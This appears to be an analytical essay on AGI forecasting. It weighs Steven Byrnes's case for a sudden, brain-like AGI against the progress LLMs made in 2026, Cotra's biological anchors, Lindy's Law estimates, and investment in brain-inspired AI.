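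Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives some reasons for the range of five to 25 years. To people who think five years is too soon, he points out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Their developers had to build huge data centres and train a large workforce, and whoever develops the next kind of AI will start with both. To people who think 25 years is too long, he answers that important ideas sometimes stay hidden for decades. Judging by how far researchers have got, he doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years.

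In an October 2025 discussion of whether AGI by 2032 was extremely unlikely, Byrnes said that if LLMs don't lead to AGI, he could accept a probability below 20% but not below 0.1%. He argued that somebody may have started on the right approach ten years ago, but nobody has heard of it because it doesn't do anything impressive yet.

Byrnes, who works on AI safety himself, guesses that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a continuous path to superintelligence. He says many of them agree, if asked, that AI methods might change a lot first, but answer every other question as if that won't happen.

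Survey questions are usually about when AGI will arrive, and seldom about what kind of machine it will be. A partial exception is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. About three quarters of the respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers predate the results described below. They also give little support to brain-like AGI, because someone who doubts scaling might expect what is missing to come from logic, robotics or a better kind of neural network.

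### How soon a new approach might come

The blogger Scott Alexander has tried to put numbers on the wait for a new approach. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which says that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. One way to write it is

P(change within T years) = T / (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so t = 9. This gives a 50% chance (9/18) of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance (3/12) within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so t = 16, which gives a 25% chance of an advance that big within about five years. He concludes that even people who think LLMs are a dead end should take seriously the possibility of AGI in the next few years.

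The rule uses no information about AI except the dates of two inventions, so it can't be very reliable. It also counts any advance of the right size, whether or not it is brain-like. If one in three such advances resembled the brain's methods, the 25% chance of a new approach within three years would mean about an 8% chance of a brain-like one, and that approach might still fall short of AGI.

Another objection is that the success of LLMs is the main reason many people expect AGI soon, so anyone who thinks LLMs can't get there should expect a longer wait. This seems partly right, but LLM development has also produced data centres, software and trained engineers that another approach could use. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and Alexander thinks most of that time went on scaling up, which a new approach could do much faster.

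### What LLMs did in 2026

*Foom & Doom 1* says that imitating human text quickly gives LLMs powerful abilities, but with a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. If this means that LLMs can't discover things nobody knew, it is wrong, because they made such discoveries in 2026.

By early August, OpenAI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. He added that LLMs could prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples. But he didn't think they were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because a machine that good and that fast would have produced far more results.

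By November, results were coming much faster. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in which AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. They also separated major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty and settled several smaller conjectures, including some for a 16-year-old using a laptop. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

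These results took an enormous amount of text. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the company's AI agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. At three quarters of a word per token, a person speaking three words a second for sixteen hours a day would need more than 1,500 years to say that much.

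Byrnes could fairly call this a workaround. He thinks LLMs lack a simple core of intelligence that people have, and that developers make up for it with computing power and labour. But a wasteful method can still reach AGI first if somebody is willing to pay for it, and this one is affordable. Willison calculates that all the problems OpenAI attempted in that effort, including the ones it didn't solve, would have cost $15 million at the public price of the company's GPT-6 Astra model, with Navier–Stokes accounting for about $6.5 million.

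### What Byrnes thinks is still missing

In July 2026, before the autumn's results, Byrnes discussed that year's earlier proofs in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* and the comments under it. He compares two kinds of learning. A teenager who starts number theory may need years of hard work to understand its most advanced parts, and her later notes would mean nothing to her younger self. A mathematician who reads an LLM's proof learns something new more in the way people learn a stranger's name, because it fits into ideas the mathematician already has.

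Byrnes adds that reinforcement learning can, in principle, do much more. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours. He says LLMs instead absorb what people have built and adjust it a little.

The autumn's proofs fit his view if specialists can follow them fairly quickly using existing ideas. A proof that depended on a large new theory, which specialists needed years to learn, would count heavily against it. But an LLM that only combined existing ideas could still be extremely capable, since a great deal of human research does the same.

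Byrnes gives an example of how reinforcement learning might improve an LLM without teaching it anything really new. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will almost never solve the problem, because its chance of success is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model succeeds 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. Byrnes wouldn't call that a new path to a solution, because each step was already within the model's reach. That may be a reasonable use of words, but the rise in the success rate from almost zero to 36% matters more for forecasting.

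The same arithmetic shows why long projects are hard. With a 95% chance of success at each step, a model would complete 200 steps about once in 28,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed 82% of the time. A model that detects and repairs its own mistakes can do better than either figure suggests. Progress on long projects therefore depends on whether errors keep getting rarer and easier to repair, as they have so far. Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) that AI models were doing tasks that take people hours and were about to reach tasks that take a day.

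Byrnes usually gives a much longer task as his example of something LLMs can't do. He says an AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help, and that today's LLMs fall "wildly, comically short" of this. He writes that if people were like LLMs, angels would have to keep stepping in to hand out tasks and keep each project on track.

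Byrnes uses this vivid example to show how far LLMs are from AGI, and it works reasonably well for that purpose. It would make a poor warning sign, though, because an AI could take over most of AI research long before it passed this test. Hardly any person could pass it alone, even an AI that had the ability from the start would need years, and banks and company law generally require a human signature.

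He also argues that billions of LLMs could not develop language and science from nothing, as billions of people did. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language, while a language model trained on no language would never come up with one. This difference in learning is real, but it matters less to the race than it seems, because LLMs don't have to start from nothing.

The main difficulty with Byrnes's position is that he finds it "tricky" to say what future LLMs will fail to do. He holds that people can figure things out in a way that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever". He is confident that LLMs will never invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, and he leans, with less confidence, against the idea that they could wipe out humanity. Nearly everything a forecaster wants to know about lies between proving the Riemann hypothesis and colonising the galaxy.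 If his claim that LLMs can't figure things out turns out to be compatible with each new thing they do, it will be close to what Yudkowsky called a mysterious answer. The company example narrowly keeps it from being one for now.

### LLMs as the inventors of brain-like AGI

LLMs might also discover the brain's algorithms themselves. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (2025) separates whether LLMs can become AGI from whether they can automate the research that improves LLMs. In one of its scenarios, LLMs automate that research but never become AGI. Such automated researchers could presumably work on other approaches to AI as well.

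In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes disagreed that LLMs would make the discovery. He expected them to help, but put that help in the same category as Google and programming libraries. That comparison looks weaker now. In the same post, he used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might defeat companies even if they spent billions of dollars on it for a decade, and seventeen months later AI had helped to prove it. The example still supports his point that a good idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but it is now also an example of AI finding one.

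His other answer was that he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, because the danger he works on begins afterwards. That is reasonable for his purposes, but whether AI helps with the research makes a big difference to the date. Suppose brain-like AGI is 15 years away at the present pace of research, and AI triples that pace after two years. The remaining 13 years of work would then take a little over four, so brain-like AGI would arrive in just over six years.

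Byrnes believes that the algorithm is fairly simple and runs on cheap hardware, which would make it easier for AI agents to find by writing and testing thousands of candidates. But he also believes that a brain-like system will look unimpressive until it is nearly an AGI. Software can check whether an AI's proof is correct, but no software can detect that a weak learning algorithm is half of a very good one. An agent that judged designs by their test scores might well discard the right one.

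AI companies would also have to choose to look for a new approach. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that leading companies won't risk pursuing one while LLMs keep improving with scale, but will quickly turn to one if the improvement stops. If so, most automated research will go into better LLMs for as long as that works.

The routes could also merge. *My research agenda and work*, by a safety researcher with a background in computational cognitive neuroscience, predicts "loosely brainlike AGI", an LLM with humanlike additions. Whether this counted as brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense would depend on which did most of the learning and deciding, the LLM or the additions.

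### The brain as a yardstick

Some forecasters estimate how much computation a brain does and ask when developers will be able to afford the same amount. This method treats the brain as a benchmark rather than a design to copy, so a forecaster can use it while expecting AGI to be an ordinary neural network.

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020. Cotra made several guesses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, most of them based on biology, and combined them into a weighted average. She then estimated when somebody would be able to pay for it. One guess, the lifetime anchor, assumes that training an AI takes about as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation:

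10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, describes Cotra's estimate that the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains, so she multiplied that amount of computation by a factor centred on 1,000, which gives 10²⁷ FLOP, or $10 billion at the same price per FLOP. She gave this estimate, the lifetime anchor, only 5% of the weight in her forecast because, if it were right, there was a good chance that companies could already have afforded to train transformative AI, and none had.

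Byrnes answered that people can't run an algorithm before someone discovers it. He assumed for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from deep learning, and that people will eventually understand it. In that case, he argued, the factor of 1,000 should be less than 1. The figure of 10¹⁵ is an estimate of what a computer needs to do the brain's work, so it already allows for the difference between cells and chips. Copying neurons is also a slow way to run an algorithm. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator.

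On those assumptions, Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning more than about 25% likely, that training would cost less than $10 million. He also thought it plausible that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of the discovery. But the starting figure is very uncertain. Joe Carlsmith, whose research it comes from, considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second reasonable. At the top of that range, the lifetime estimate rises from $10 million to $1 billion.

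Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in 2021 because the amount of computation in a brain doesn't determine how much a machine needs if the machine works differently. By the method's reasoning, he pointed out, AGI should have arrived as soon as computers could draw the brain's 20 watts. He also thought that researchers would find new AI methods long before Cotra's median date in the 2050s, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

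Cotra's date now looks too late, mainly because she underestimated the growth of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power developers use with the efficiency of their algorithms. According to Alexander, Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, because computing power grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3 times as efficient. A trillionfold gap takes about 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on a single paper about image recognition, and had said that she spent less time on this part than on any other.

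In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model updated to account for AI speeding up AI research, and its median was 2043. John Crox recalculated it with newer data and got 2030.

Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before the 2050s, but that the new methods had not appeared as of February 2026. Progress came from the approach Cotra had assumed, and was faster than she expected. Her stranger anchors made little difference because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. The brain may therefore have been a decent yardstick, though Alexander allows that this could have been luck.

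The forecast did well because it followed the growth of ordinary deep learning, so none of this is evidence for a brain-like design. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times the lifetime estimate, and was not an AGI. Cotra could explain this by saying that computers learn less efficiently than brains, while Byrnes could say that LLMs use the wrong algorithm.

### Why Byrnes expects a sudden arrival

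By 2025 Byrnes had lowered his estimate. *Foom & Doom 1* guesses that someone could train a human-level AGI from scratch with a thousandth of the computation that LLMs used in 2022. Taking GPT-4 as the comparison, that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, or a fiftieth of the lifetime estimate. Ten of the H100 chips that AI companies use, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, would need

2 × 10²² / 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

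With one good gaming graphics card, it might take many months. Byrnes says this guess rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the post.

He expects the first such AGI to surprise nearly everyone. An LLM becomes useful early because it starts by imitating people. A brain-like AGI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and would attract little money or attention until it could do things that LLMs can't. Most of the difficult research would therefore happen while the approach still looked irrelevant.

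After that, Byrnes thinks, progress would be very fast. Developers could give the system more artificial neurons, run it faster, and make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in the neuroscience literature, which he estimates at 100,000 papers and which would make more sense once somebody understood roughly how the brain works. He guesses that getting from an obviously relevant system to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on LLMs. He expects this to take at most two calendar years, and possibly no time at all if one training run passes both points.

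The AI would not need to improve itself for this to happen, although it might. Governments would have trouble preventing it. They can watch a few giant data centres, but Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could train an AGI of this kind.

An obvious objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs like this are rare, but says people could have made some valuable inventions much earlier, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. These comparisons don't support his case very well, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year trying to improve suitcases. His better argument is that the human brain shows that a method exists and that neuroscientists still can't explain how it works.

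### Would there be warning signs?

A reply under the post argues that the arrival would be more gradual. Somebody will have an inefficient version of a new method before anyone has an efficient one. A large company could run the inefficient version on a huge cluster and use it to automate much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The reply also argues that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, but developing them took many years of research.

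The reply draws a different lesson from AlphaZero, too. It measures skill in standard deviations above the median Go player, and puts a skilled player at 2 and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. Multiplying the computing power by ten bought roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations, so the climb took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, the reply expects only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase around the level of top human experts. If that rate held for the whole climb, it would take

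10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much computation

If ten chips could produce a skilled human-level AI in 23 days, producing a strongly superhuman one in the same time would take 380,000. The largest AI companies have that many chips, but hobbyists don't.

The reply's best point is that developers could mix the approaches. People don't learn by pure imitation, but a company could train an early brain-like system on human text or attach it to an LLM. The system would then be useful and make money sooner, and everyone would have more warning. Byrnes thinks such imitation would add nothing that LLMs don't already do better. The history of ideas borrowed from the brain supports the reply, because engineers have nearly always taken one part and combined it with whatever else worked. But a gradual arrival could still be quick. The reply is mostly about whether there would be a year or more of visible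 progress, and a year is not long to prepare for superintelligence.

### What the money shows

Some investors are funding brain-inspired AI. Deutscher reports that Flourish's $500 million funding round in June 2026 valued the company at $2.5 billion. Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and Alphabet's investment arm GV also invested. Astera, the institute where Byrnes works, has funded brain-inspired AGI research through a programme called Obelisk, while also supporting Byrnes, who warns about such research.

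An investment shows that somebody thinks the possible reward justifies the risk, which can be true even when a project will almost certainly fail. Suppose Flourish would be worth a trillion dollars if it discovered the brain's core algorithm, and nothing if it didn't. A price of $2.5 billion would then make sense to someone who put the chance of success at 0.25% and ignored the years of waiting. The investors may also have a more modest goal in mind, because Flourish wants to build models that use much less power than LLMs. It says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain. A company that closed part of that gap could make a lot of money without getting any closer to AGI.

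Investors have put far more into LLMs than into brain-like AGI, and AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. A funding gap like this would usually decide which approach to AI gets a serious trial first, but it matters less for brain-like AGI if Byrnes is right about the hardware it needs. At $10 million each, Flourish could pay for 50 full training runs of the size in the lifetime estimate. In his view, the company still lacks a necessary idea, and it isn't clear that more money would produce one. The Human Brain Project spent hundreds of millions of euros without finding it.
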